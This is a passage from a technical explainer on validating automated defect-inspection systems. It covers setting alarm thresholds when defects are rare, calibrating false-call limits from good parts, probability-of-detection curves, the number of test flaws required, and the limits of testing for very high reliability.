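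It also helps to make the test defects by a different method from the training defects. A network trained on implanted signals may learn to recognize some trace left by the implanting software. That would raise its score on a test with more implants, but not on a test with cracks grown in a separate mock-up.

Copies of one flaw do not count as separate flaws. Lindgren says that resampling the same data is unacceptable unless the analysis accounts for the resulting correlation. Bodies that approve inspections set their own conditions for such data, but any validation report can at least state how many physical flaws its images were made from. For the Finnish network, reporting "86 out of 86 images, made from three cracks" is more informative than reporting a detection rate of 100%.

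## Setting the alarm threshold when almost every part is good

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more defects but also flags more good parts. On a safety-critical production line, good parts can outnumber defective ones by thousands to one, so even with a small false-call rate, nearly all the alarms can be false.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a factory inspects a million parts, of which 100 are defective. The system flags 95 of the defective parts and misses five. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good parts, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, a precision of 0.94%, so inspectors check about 106 flagged parts for each defective part they find.

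Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for any set of rates:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-call rate. The numerator is the share of all parts that are both defective and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all parts that are flagged. In the example, πd is 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.000095 and (1 − π)f is 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999, so the formula again gives 0.94%.

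The alarms are still useful, because an alarm raises the chance that a part is defective from 0.01% to 0.94%, and a pass lowers it to about one in 198,000. But for half of the alarms to be real while the system still finds 95% of the defects, it could flag only about one good part in 10,500.

### What accuracy and AUROC hide

A builder who tests this model on 500 defective and 500 good parts would see nothing wrong with it:

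| Measure | Test set (500 of 1,000 defective) | Factory (100 of 1,000,000 defective) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real alarms | 475 | 95 |
| False calls | 5 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 99.0% | 0.94% |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| AUROC | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The AUROC assumes that the scores of good and defective parts follow two bell curves of equal width.

Accuracy is higher in the factory than in the test, because nearly all the parts there are good and the system passes 99% of those. Accuracy also counts a miss and a false call as equally bad, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. Their review of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of them.

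AUROC is the same in both columns because it compares one defective part with one good part at a time, so the number of good parts makes no difference. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that AUROC equals 1 minus the average false-call rate when the threshold is set at the score of each defective part in turn. In the example, that average is about 0.25%, which means that, on average, about 2,500 good parts score higher than a defective one.

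Some researchers prefer average precision, a version of the area under the precision-recall curve, because unlike AUROC it depends on the base rate. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a simulated example with a rare class in which AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is only 0.32. McDermott and colleagues warn against assuming that such measures are always better for rare events. Average precision improves most when errors among the highest-scoring cases are corrected, but a safety inspector should worry most about faint defects with low scores. For approving a system, the detection rate and false-call rate at the chosen threshold are more useful than AUROC or average precision.

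### Thresholds chosen with real defects

Many benchmarks choose the threshold that gives the best result on labelled defects, which a new production line doesn't have. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026) describes the same practice in a detector for abnormal operating cycles at SAFARI-1, a nuclear research reactor. Its developers tried thresholds between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the normal scores and kept the one with the highest F1, which they could calculate only because they already had abnormal cycles.

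A threshold chosen this way may miss defects that engineers had no examples of when they chose it. Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026), in *The Threshold Paradox*, tested this on MVTec AD by hiding some defects while they set the threshold. When they hid two variants of surface damage on tiles, the resulting threshold missed 28 of the 30 images with that damage, whereas a threshold set using all the defects caught all 30. Hiding a random 90% of the defects also led to misses on leather, where the resulting threshold missed 30 of 92 defects.

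They then set thresholds from good training images alone. The accuracy of Dinomaly, a reconstruction method, fell from 98% to 79%, although it found every defect. If the 79% is for the whole test set, in which 467 of the 1,725 images are good, Dinomaly wrongly flagged roughly three-quarters of the good images.

The likely cause is that a detector gives lower scores to the images it trained on than to new good images. In PatchCore, for example, a training patch in the memory bank is at distance zero from its nearest match, which is itself, but a patch from a new good part has no exact match there. Engineers therefore need to keep some good parts out of training and use them to calibrate the threshold. Cools and colleagues reserved a quarter of the good training images for this in their own method and reached 95% accuracy. MVTec AD 2 includes a separate folder of defect-free validation images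 that developers can use in the same way.

A test set with too many defects can also hide a threshold that is far too low. This may have happened with FLASH, which sets thresholds using generated defects. On four of the eight products in MVTec AD 2, all five detectors that Das and colleagues tested with it had exactly the same whole-image F1, such as 88.24% on sheet metal. Five different detectors are unlikely to tie by chance, but they would tie if they all flagged every image. Flagging every image in a set of 90 defective and 24 good ones gives an F1 of 88.24%, and the sheet-metal test set did contain 90 defective images. In the million-part factory, a system that flagged every part would have a precision of 0.01%.

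### Setting the threshold from good parts alone

The obvious method is to score a sample of good parts and set the threshold at a chosen percentile of their scores. *Algorithms for Detecting Shape Defects in Concentrated Solar Power Plant Components* (2026) does this for solar collectors. A tolerance derived from theory had rejected almost every collector, so the researchers set the limit at 31.67 mm, the 95th percentile for sound collectors. They note that the 5% false-call rate on those same collectors follows from this choice and is not a finding.

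A threshold's false-call rate could be higher on new parts than on the parts used to set it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 sets of scores and chose a threshold for each that gave a 5% false-call rate on that set. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-call rate below 5%.

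A stricter rule, which goes back to work by the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941, allows for bad luck in the sample. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, a study from August, applies it to inspection images. Suppose the factory wants a false-call rate of at most α, such as 1%, with 95% confidence:

1. Engineers score m good parts that played no role in training and rank the scores.
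2. They consider setting the threshold at the k-th highest score. This is high enough if at least k of the m parts belong to the top α of all the good parts that the process makes.
3. Nobody knows which parts those are, but each part has a probability α of being one of them. The number in the sample therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of sixes in m rolls of a die.
4. They choose the largest k for which the chance of having at least k such parts is 95% or more:

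   1 − Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ ≥ 0.95, summing over j from 0 to k − 1

   where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j parts out of m.
5. The system flags any new part that scores above the threshold.

The smallest usable sample follows from setting k to 1, which puts the threshold at the highest score in the sample. That threshold is too low only if none of the m parts belongs to the top 1%. Each part has a 99% chance of not belonging, so the chance that none of them does is 0.99ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 5%:

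0.99ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

With 298 parts the chance of failure is 5.004%, and with 299 it is 4.95%, so 299 is the minimum. Using the second-highest score would give a lower threshold and so require more parts (473). The rule assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, so it gives no basis for setting a threshold above the highest observed score.

A larger sample lets engineers set the threshold at a less extreme score. With 1,000 good parts, the threshold under the rule is the fifth-highest score, so four of the parts score above it. A plain 99th-percentile threshold would leave ten above it.

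The table gives the minimum for several limits. The last column applies each limit to the million-part factory and assumes that the system still finds 95% of the defects, although it would normally find fewer at a stricter threshold.

| False-call limit | Fewest good parts | Precision in the factory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 0.09% |
| 5% | 59 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8.7% |
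| 0.01% | 29,956 | 49% |

The parts also have to be independent. Ten photographs of each of 30 hubs do not count as 300 parts, and 300 hubs drilled with one tool on one day may vary much less than hubs from a year's production.

With only 299 calibration parts, the threshold is the highest score, so one defective part that inspectors had passed could set it. The system would then miss every similar defect that scored the same or lower. The false-call guarantee would still look sound because it doesn't cover missed defects.

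95% confidence means the procedure can fail up to one time in 20. Deng set six thresholds for images of magnetic tiles, aiming for a false-call rate of at most 10%. Five met the limit on 786 new good images, and the sixth flagged 12.3% of them.

### When the process changes

The binomial calculation assumes that future good parts come from the same process as the calibration parts, and that the camera and model stay the same. If a new lamp raises the scores of all good parts, more than 1% of them may exceed the old threshold. If it lowers their scores, defects may also fall below the threshold, while the drop in false calls looks like an improvement.

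Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, measured this effect for thresholds set from four good images per product. Four images can support a limit no lower than 20%, because a new good image has a one-in-five chance of scoring highest of the five. This limit holds only on average over many samples, which is a weaker guarantee than 95% confidence. On clean images from MVTec AD, the false-call rate was 21.2%, close to the target. When they added random noise to the test images, the rate rose to 34.1%, and the middle half of the 15 products ranged from 17% to 48%. On VisA, the same noise left the rate below 15%, so engineers can't assume that a given change will affect every product equally.

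Using eight good images reduced the rate under noise to 28.1%, which was still above the limit. A larger sample of clean images describes clean images more accurately, but this helps little once the images are noisy.

Thai and Nguyen show that when a manufacturer reuses a threshold from its other products, the sample size is the number of products, not the number of images. By the same arithmetic as for parts, 95% confidence in a 5% limit on a new product would require at least 59 earlier products, even if none had produced a false call. Those products would also have to be a random sample of the kind that the new one belongs to, a condition few makers of engine parts could meet.

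Deng recommends considering recalibration after a change to the detector, camera, lighting, tooling, material or process. Volvo's new drill was such a change. Recalibration can bring false calls back under the limit, but it can't restore a detector's ability to tell good parts from bad ones. *SuperAD* reports that the AU-PRO of another detector, MSFlow, fell by 51.1% under mixed lighting. AU-PRO is calculated over many thresholds, so a poor choice of threshold does not explain the drop.

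### How many defects a calibrated threshold finds

Deng tested three detectors on the printed car trim from *ISP-AD*, which includes images from three optical set-ups. Deng split the good images at random three times, each time using 300 for training, 150 for calibration and 200 to measure the false-call rate. The false-call limit was 10%, a benchmark setting that Deng does not recommend for production in general. With 150 good parts for calibration, the rule can support limits as low as 1.98%. Average false-call rates were between 4.8% and 6.8%.

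A detector that compares patches using DINOv2 features had the best AUROC, 97.4%. At its calibrated threshold, it found 70.7% of the point defects, such as scratches. Depending on how the images were divided, it found from 15 to 29 of the same 33 defects (45.5% to 87.9%), so a builder who tried only one division could have reported either extreme. AUROC varied by only about 0.6 points across the divisions.

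Part of the gap between the AUROC of 97.4% and the detection rate of 70.7% may arise because the AUROC covers every type of defect, while the detection rate covers only point defects, which may be harder to find. That doesn't explain the variation between divisions. Other results also show that AUROC is a poor guide to the detection rate at a particular threshold. On images from different optical set-ups, two detectors had AUROCs of 92.3% and 92.7% but found 31.3% and 56.5% of the point defects.

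The best detector also flagged 6.8% of the good images. At those rates, the million-part factory would have about 68,000 alarms, 71 of them for defective parts.

Deng also checked whether the alarms on defective images pointed to the defect. In 230 of these 378 alarms, a top-scoring spot overlapped the defect's outline. This suggests the detectors responded to the defects, but a detector that always responds to the middle of the picture would also do well if most defects are there, so Deng compared each image's top-scoring spots with the outlines of defects in other images.

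For the detector with the 97.4% AUROC, 68.7% of defective images had an alarm that overlapped their own defect, and 68.0% had one that overlapped the location of a defect from another image. The overlap was clearly better than chance in only one of the nine combinations of detector and optical set-up, which was the DINOv2 detector on a different set-up (38.2% against 12.3%). On the magnetic tiles, both detectors clearly beat chance.

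The other alarms may still have been correct responses to scratches, because if every scratch is in the same place, a correct alarm will also overlap the outlines from other images. The finding matters because a detector that responded to something else, such as a printed edge near the scratches, would fail when a scratch appeared elsewhere.

### Weighing a miss against a false call

The binomial rule turns a false-call limit into a threshold, but it doesn't tell engineers what the limit should be. That depends on costs. If M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of a false call, the expected cost per part is

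π(1 − d)M + (1 − π)fF

The first term covers defective parts that pass inspection, and the second covers good parts that someone checks unnecessarily. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of drone inspection of power lines, adds a third term for items that the model does not classify and sends to a person.

The table shows three thresholds for the same hypothetical model in the million-part factory. A false call costs $10. A miss costs $1 million in one case, which is low for a part whose failure can kill people, and $1,000 in the other.

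| Threshold | Defects missed | False calls | Precision | Total cost, $1 million per miss | Total cost, $1,000 per miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 19 | 1,000 | 7.5% | $19.0 million | $29,000 |
| Middle | 5 | 9,999 | 0.94% | $5.1 million | $105,000 |
| Low | 2 | 29,997 | 0.33% | $2.3 million | $302,000 |

The high threshold has by far the best precision and is the right choice for the cheap part. But for the dangerous part, it costs more than eight times as much as the low threshold. Low precision alone is therefore a poor reason to reject an inspection system, as long as inspectors can keep checking flagged parts carefully when almost all of them are good.

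Flores and colleagues show that if the score is an accurate probability that the part is defective, the best threshold is the cost of acting on an alarm divided by the loss from a miss. With a $10 check and a $1 million miss, the system should flag any part with at least a one in 100,000 chance of being defective. The average part in this factory has a one in 10,000 chance, so even a part nearly ten times less likely than average to be defective would be worth flagging. However, anomaly scores are usually distances rather than probabilities, and converting them reliably takes more defects than most factories have, so it is more realistic to compare a few thresholds, as in the table.

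The relative cost of missed warnings and false alarms can also change which model is best. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares models that detect early signs of machine failure. One of them, ADANN, had a lower total cost than one of its two strongest rivals only if a false alarm cost more than about half as much as a missed warning. For the other rival, the threshold was about a third. ADANN is therefore the wrong choice when a miss is thousands of times worse than a false alarm.

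The formula requires a detection rate, which nobody can measure for a defect type that has never been seen. The calculated cost therefore leaves out unseen types, which is a reason to set the threshold lower than the known defects alone would justify.

### Adding a second inspection stage

A second stage examines only the parts that the first one flags. If the second model keeps 98% of the real defects among the 10,094 alarms and 2% of the false calls, about 93 real defects and 200 good parts remain, so precision rises from 0.94% to about 32%. But the overall detection rate falls from 95% to 93.1% (0.95 × 0.98), because the second model releases about two defective parts that the first had caught.

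The same costs determine whether this is worthwhile. The second model saves about 9,800 checks, worth $98,000. The extra misses cost about $1.9 million if each one costs $1 million, and about $1,900 if each one costs $1,000. For the dangerous part, it would be better for people to check all 10,094.

Circuit-board makers have tried placing a model between the automatic optical inspection and the people who check its alarms, as *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) describes. A defective board that the model passes is called a "slip". Filtering alarms this way can greatly improve precision. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites a filter that raised one detector's F1 from 46% to 78%, but warns that aggressive filtering may also remove real defects.

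The 2% in the example is probably too low if it comes from a test on ordinary good parts. The first stage has already flagged the good parts that reach the second, so they are likely to look more like defects than most good parts do.

The bigger danger is a second stage that recognises only known defects. An anomaly detector might flag an overheated hole, a defect absent from its training data, and a classifier trained on pores and scratches could then dismiss the flag as a false call and release the part. Volvo's second check of the marked hole in the Pensacola hub failed in much the same way.

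## How many defects a validation test needs

Once engineers have fixed the threshold, they can test how many defects the system finds. A system that finds three cracks out of three in a test could still miss a third of all cracks. Engineers can support a claim of 90% detection if the system finds all of about 30 flaws of the same type and size, and a claim of 99% if it finds all of about 300. Results on pores or scratches, however many are tested, can't support a claim about cracks.

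### The probability-of-detection curve

Large flaws are usually easier to find than small ones, so a single detection rate depends on which sizes happen to be in the test. Early researchers therefore sorted cracks into size groups and calculated a rate for each. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook for planning such tests, explains that narrow groups contain too few cracks to give a reliable rate, while wide groups mix easy cracks with hard ones.

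Engineers now fit a probability-of-detection (POD) curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw as a function of its size. Each test flaw contributes its size, a, and a result, which is a hit if the system found it and a miss if it did not. The usual choice is a logistic curve:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ ln a)))

β₁ controls how steeply the curve rises, and β₀ moves it towards larger or smaller sizes. Software finds the pair of values that makes the observed hits and misses most probable. The curve fits some data better with a in place of ln a.

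Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, fitted this curve to a neural network's results on 239 photographs of cracks with known lengths. They obtained β₀ = −1.890 and β₁ = 0.858. For a 50 mm crack, ln a is 3.912, so the exponent is −(−1.890 + 0.858 × 3.912) = −1.467 and the POD is 81%. The table compares the network with human inspectors, using a curve from DNV GL, a company that certifies ships and structures.

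| Crack length | Neural network | Human inspectors (DNV GL) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mm | 52% | 22% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 57% |
| 117 mm | 90% | 75% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 88% |

The curve reaches 90% at a size called a90, which is 117 mm for the network. A different set of 239 cracks would have given a slightly different curve. Kompanets and colleagues therefore consider every pair of β values that fits the data nearly as well as the best pair, and take the lowest of the resulting curves at each length. Such a lower curve reaches 90% at a90/95, the size at which we can be 95% confident that flaws are found at least 90% of the time. It is larger than a90, and the gap narrows with more test flaws.

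The comparison with people is weaker than it appears in the table. The team could use only cracks whose length an inspector had marked on the steel, so people had already found every crack in the test. The marks are visible in the photographs and may have helped the network. The network also made false calls in 20% of the images at this setting.

The 90/95 target is a convention. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) traces it to aircraft engineers who called the choice arbitrary in 1979. It can still be useful in design. NASA's engineers, for example, assume that a part has a flaw of the reliably detectable size in the worst position, and check that the part would still survive its working life.

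### Choosing the test flaws

The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 flaws for hit/miss data and at least 40 if the system also records the strength of its response, such as the height of an echo. To measure false calls, it also recommends three times as many flaw-free places as flawed ones, which means 180 for a hit/miss test with 60 flaws. Using 120 flaws instead of 60 gives a significantly more precise result.

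Signal strength carries more information than a hit or a miss because it shows how far the signal was from the detection threshold. Suppose an echo grows by 10 units per millimetre of crack depth, individual echoes scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 5 units, and the threshold is 20 units. The average echo reaches the threshold at a depth of 2 mm, so the system finds half of the cracks that deep. To find 90%, the average echo must be 26.4 units, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold, so a90 is 2.64 mm.

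This calculation requires a straight-line relationship and bell-shaped scatter of constant width. Kompanets and colleagues found that their network's confidence scores did not scatter that way, so they used hits and misses instead. Virkkunen and colleagues also used hits and misses for their ultrasonic network, because finding flaws in noisy welds depends on recognising patterns as well as on signal strength. A builder testing a machine-learning model should therefore plan for at least 60 flaws unless the model's scores meet these conditions.

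The sizes of the flaws matter as much as their number. Cracks that the system always finds or always misses give little information about where the probability-of-detection curve rises. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023), in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, cite advice to choose sizes with between a 3% and a 97% chance of detection, and to expect misses on 30% to 50% of the flaws. A test needs some misses to locate the curve, although a developer used to high benchmark scores might mistake that miss rate for a bad result.

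Repeated inspections of one flaw, like copies of it, do not count as separate flaws. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) had five people each inspect simulated X-ray images of 105 weld cracks twice, which produced 1,050 results from only 105 cracks. The depth at which a crack became visible varied far more between cracks (a standard deviation of 14.9 micrometres) than between inspectors (4.1) or repeated inspections (2.1). One reason is that a tight crack can go from obvious to invisible when it tilts a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam.

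The team's estimates imply an a90 of about 53 micrometres. If every crack had been a copy of one typical crack, the same calculation would have given about 39 micrometres. Testing on copies can therefore make a system look better than it is and the result look more certain. Xia and colleagues note that an average over all cracks may be too optimistic when safety is at stake, and suggest reporting the POD for cracks that are harder to detect.

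Two inspections of the same crack can also share blind spots, just as two models can. Running a model with fixed settings on the same image a second time adds no information.

The choice of formula also affects the result. On one set of data, the Department of Defense obtained an a90/95 of 5.0 mm using crack size and 5.3 mm using the logarithm of crack size. It warns against trying several formulas and reporting the smallest result.

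### Why 29 hits in 29 trials show 90%

A simpler test covers only one flaw size. Parker and colleagues describe NASA's version, in which an inspector has to find all 29 flaws of the same nominal size, mixed with flaw-free pieces.

The number follows from the same arithmetic as the minimum number of good parts in the previous section, with independent results and a 90% chance of finding each flaw:

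0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

With 29 flaws, a system that finds 90% would pass 4.7% of the time, and a worse system would pass less often. Finding all 29 therefore shows a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Showing 99% takes 299 flaws, the same as the number of good parts needed for a 1% false-call limit. A test can also allow a miss if it includes more flaws:

| Detection rate to show | Flaws needed with no misses | Flaws needed with one miss |
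| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

*All at 95% confidence*

A system usually has to find well over 90% of such flaws to pass. One that finds 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, and one that finds 99% has a 75% chance. A builder who wants a good chance of passing at 90% should either have a system that finds close to 99% or choose in advance a larger test that allows some misses.

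Repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a true detection rate of 90% and independent misses. Each version has less than a 5% chance of finding all 29 flaws, but the chance that at least one of them does is 38%. Developers can produce ten versions in an afternoon, so they need to choose the final version before the test and keep the test flaws out of its development.

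### NASA's 1973 crack sizes

A large test can still mislead if the analysis combines easy flaws with hard ones. In 1973, a study for the Space Shuttle programme tested inspectors on 420 fatigue cracks in aluminium panels. NASA used the results to set standard crack sizes that most qualified inspectors should be able to find reliably, and several of its current standard sizes come from that work.

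The 1973 analysis grouped cracks of different sizes to get enough of them for the binomial calculation. In one group for eddy current inspection, the cracks ranged from 0.43 to 4.5 mm deep. The analysis treated the size of the smallest crack in the group as reliably detectable, even if most of the detections came from much deeper cracks.

Parker and colleagues reanalysed the results by fitting curves. For X-ray inspection, the standard crack depth rose from 70% of the metal's thickness to 83%, or from about 3.7 to 4.4 mm in the thicker panels. The old sizes for the other methods were generally too small as well, except for penetrant inspection, where a square-root error in 1973 had happened to make the size large enough to be safe.

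The test pieces may also have made the inspectors' results look better than they should have. Technicians had chemically etched the panels, which X-ray inspection does not normally require, and the etching made many cracks visible to the naked eye. There were no crack-free pieces, so the study could not measure false calls. NASA knows of no failure caused by the old sizes, which suggests that other safety margins made up for the error. But the reanalysis shows that even a test with 420 flaws can give a wrong result if the data are grouped badly.

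### Reporting each defect type separately

Combining defect types can hide a much larger failure than combining sizes. Suppose a builder tests a system on 500 defects of similar size and reports that it found 98% of them. The lower bound is the lowest detection rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence:

| Defect type | Found | Detection rate | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pores | 300 of 300 | 100% | 99.0% |
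| Scratches | 190 of 190 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Overheated drill holes | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
| All types in the test | 490 of 500 | 98% | 96.6% |
| Fatigue cracks | None tested | Unknown | None |

The system missed every overheated hole, but its overall detection rate was still 98% because these holes made up only 2% of the test. That rate is a fair estimate for future defects only if the defect types occur in the same proportions. If a worn drill raised the share of overheated holes to 20%, the detection rate would fall to 80% even though the system had not changed.

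The test gives no bound at all for fatigue cracks, because it included none.

The Department of Defense illustrates the same point with fruit. If a grapefruit weighs a pound and a grape weighs a hundredth of a pound, their average is about half a pound, which is not close to either weight. Weighing more of each makes the average more precise but no more useful for predicting the weight of the next piece of fruit.

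A POD curve has a similar limitation. The logistic formula with a positive β₁ always approaches 100% as flaws get larger, but a classifier with no feature for colour could miss a discoloured patch of any size. The 2023 edition of ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* warns that finding one size of flaw reliably does not guarantee finding a larger one. It limits each result to specific examination conditions, a known range of sizes and a clearly defined flaw.

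Testing every defect type properly takes many flaws. With 12 known types, showing 90% detection at one size for each would take 348 flaws, and fitting a separate curve to each would take at least 720. Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, describe the same problem in nuclear inspection. Showing 95% detection takes 59 flaws without a miss, and engineers would have to repeat this for every defect type of concern.

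Engineers can sometimes use fewer defects by testing only the examples of a type that are hardest to detect. Gandossi and Simola calculate that finding 10 out of 10 of the hardest flaws gives about as much confidence in detecting the rest as finding 20 out of 20 ordinary ones. This only works if the engineers know which flaws are hardest, and they can be less sure of that for a neural network than for a person, as the Oak Ridge results with saw cuts and cracks showed.

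At a minimum, a validation report can list the number of flaws of each type next to the number found. Readers can then see that a result of 5 out of 5 is weak evidence, because the lower confidence bound on the detection rate is only 55%.

### Leaving one defect type out

A builder cannot test a defect that nobody has seen, but can imitate the situation by treating a known type as if it were new. A leave-one-type-out test works as follows:

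1. Engineers group the defects by cause and appearance. If dents and "dings" are the same thing under two names, they belong in one group.
2. They remove one group from everything used to build the system, including the training images, the artificial defects and any defects used to set the threshold.
3. They train the system again and set its threshold by the usual procedure.
4. They measure the detection rate on the withheld type, along with the false-call rate on new good parts.
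5. They put the type back and repeat the process for each of the others.

Removing a defect type only from the training images does not make it a fair test of unseen defects, because engineers may still use that type when they set the threshold or make other design choices. Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi's experiment with tiles showed that a detector can miss nearly all defects of a type that engineers hid only while setting the threshold. For an anomaly detector trained only on good parts, knowledge of a defect type may enter only through the threshold and other design choices.

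Here is a hypothetical result with 40 test defects of each type:

| Type | Found when included in training | Found when withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pores | 40 | 38 |
| Scratches | 39 | 34 |
| Dents | 38 | 30 |
| Corrosion | 37 | 26 |
| Hairline cracks | 36 | 8 |
| Total | 190 of 200 (95%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |

The system finds 95% of defects when it has trained on every type, but only 68% when each type is missing from its training data. The worst case matters more than the average, and here the worst case is cracks, of which the system finds only 20% when it has trained on none. A builder should therefore look for a better sensor or a second model before relying on the system to find unfamiliar defects that look like cracks.

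The test has 200 defects but only five types, so it gives a poor idea of how the system would handle a sixth. If the next type were a random draw from the same pool as these five, it would have a one in six chance of being the hardest of the six. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of types in the pool are no harder than the hardest one tested, a builder would need to test 29 types, which is more than most factories have.

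New defect types are not drawn at random from the same pool as known ones, and the known ones are probably easier to detect. They are known because some inspection has already found them. Engineers chose the camera, lighting and image size with these defects in mind, and retraining the model does not undo those choices. A type withheld from training may also resemble one that was included, as a dent resembles a shallow scratch. If engineers improve the design after each round of testing, they also gradually fit it to the withheld types.

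Some unfamiliar defects will be easier to find than the test suggests, because a broken tool can leave damage that anyone would notice. The test may also underestimate the final system, which has more training examples than the retrained one. But the dangerous defects are the ones that get past the other checks, and these are likely to be harder to find than average. It is therefore safer to treat a good result as a sign that the system can find some unfamiliar defects, and a bad result as a reason to change the system.

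### Estimating how often new types appear

The leave-one-type-out test estimates how well a system might find a new type of defect, and the Good–Turing estimate described earlier roughly estimates how often new types appear. If 6 of 200 recorded defects are each the only one of their type, about 3% of future defects should be of unrecorded types.

Suppose an engineer removes each of the 200 records in turn and checks whether the other 199 include a defect of the same type. For six of the records, they do not, so each of those six defects would have been a new type to someone who had only the other records. A reasonable estimate of the chance that the next defect will be a new type is therefore 6 in 200, or 3%.

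Six is a small count, so the estimate is rough. With n records, f₁ types seen once and f₂ types seen twice, a standard approximation for its error is

standard error ≈ √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n

If three types each appear twice, the standard error is √(5.82 + 6) / 200, or 1.7 percentage points. The true share could easily be 1% or 6%.

A builder can combine the two estimates. If 3% of future defects are of new types and the system finds 68% of those, the new-type defects it misses will be about 1% of all defects. If it finds only 20% of them, as with the hairline cracks, they will be 2.4%.

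The estimate can fail after a change of drill or supplier, and it also requires independent records. If one broken tool damages 40 parts in a shift, that defect type goes from no records to 40 without ever having exactly one. Engineers should therefore count those 40 parts as one record.

The estimate also depends on how finely inspectors divide defects into types. It rises if they record each oddly shaped scratch as its own type.

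Missed defects are harder to correct for because they are never recorded. Suppose the inspection finds 95% of familiar defects but only 30% of new ones. If new types make up 3% of the defects it finds, they make up about 9% of all defects in the inspected parts. The estimate is therefore most misleading for factories whose inspection is worst at finding new types.

### What testing alone cannot show

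The number of defects needed grows quickly as the target becomes stricter. Suppose one part in 10,000 is defective and the manufacturer wants inspection to let through at most one defective part per billion inspected. The system can then miss at most one defect in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take a test on about 300,000 separate defects with no misses, even if the manufacturer knew every defect type in advance.

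Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for such software is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the arithmetic above, showing that software meets this target would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than 300 years.

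Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several less reliable programs as a way to reduce testing. If two programs failed independently, the pair could be reliable enough even if each had a failure rate high enough to measure. But showing that they are independent enough would take as much testing as before. A builder who runs a classifier alongside an anomaly detector has the same difficulty, since a few defect types that both miss could account for nearly all the remaining misses.

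Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) using Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief with evidence. They showed that someone who starts with almost no opinion about a system and then sees it run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

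Suppose an inspection system finds all n flaws in a validation test. If every detection rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that the system will find all of the next n flaws is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). After it finds 300 out of 300, the chance that it will find all of the next 300 is 50.1%. Much greater confidence would have to come from something besides the test.

Engineers often have other evidence, such as physical calculations, results on similar parts and knowledge of how cracks grow. Gandossi and Simola propose counting this evidence as a number of imaginary trials. They start with the same flat prior and describe the belief with a beta distribution, a curve whose two parameters both begin at 1. Each hit adds 1 to the first parameter, and each miss adds 1 to the second.

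In one of their examples, a system finds 18 flaws out of 18, which supports a detection rate of at least 85.4% with 95% confidence. Experts judge that the engineering evidence is worth another ten hits. The total of 28 raises the bound to 90.2%, so the system meets the 90/95 target with 18 real flaws. (The flat prior counts as roughly one extra hit, which is why 28 are enough instead of 29.)

Weaker evidence saves less testing. In another example, the target is 80% detection, which normally takes 13 hits out of 13. The engineers have evidence worth ten trials, but it suggests that the system would miss some flaws, so it counts as 9.3 hits and 0.7 misses. The system then needs 11 hits out of 11, only two fewer. Slightly worse evidence would raise the number of real flaws needed above 13, which makes sense if the evidence gives a reason to doubt the system.

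This method makes good use of what engineers know about familiar defects and requires them to state how much they rely on judgement. However, someone still has to decide whether a set of calculations is worth three trials or ten. Gandossi and Simola also note that an error in the engineering evidence can influence the choice of test flaws, so the same mistake may count twice.

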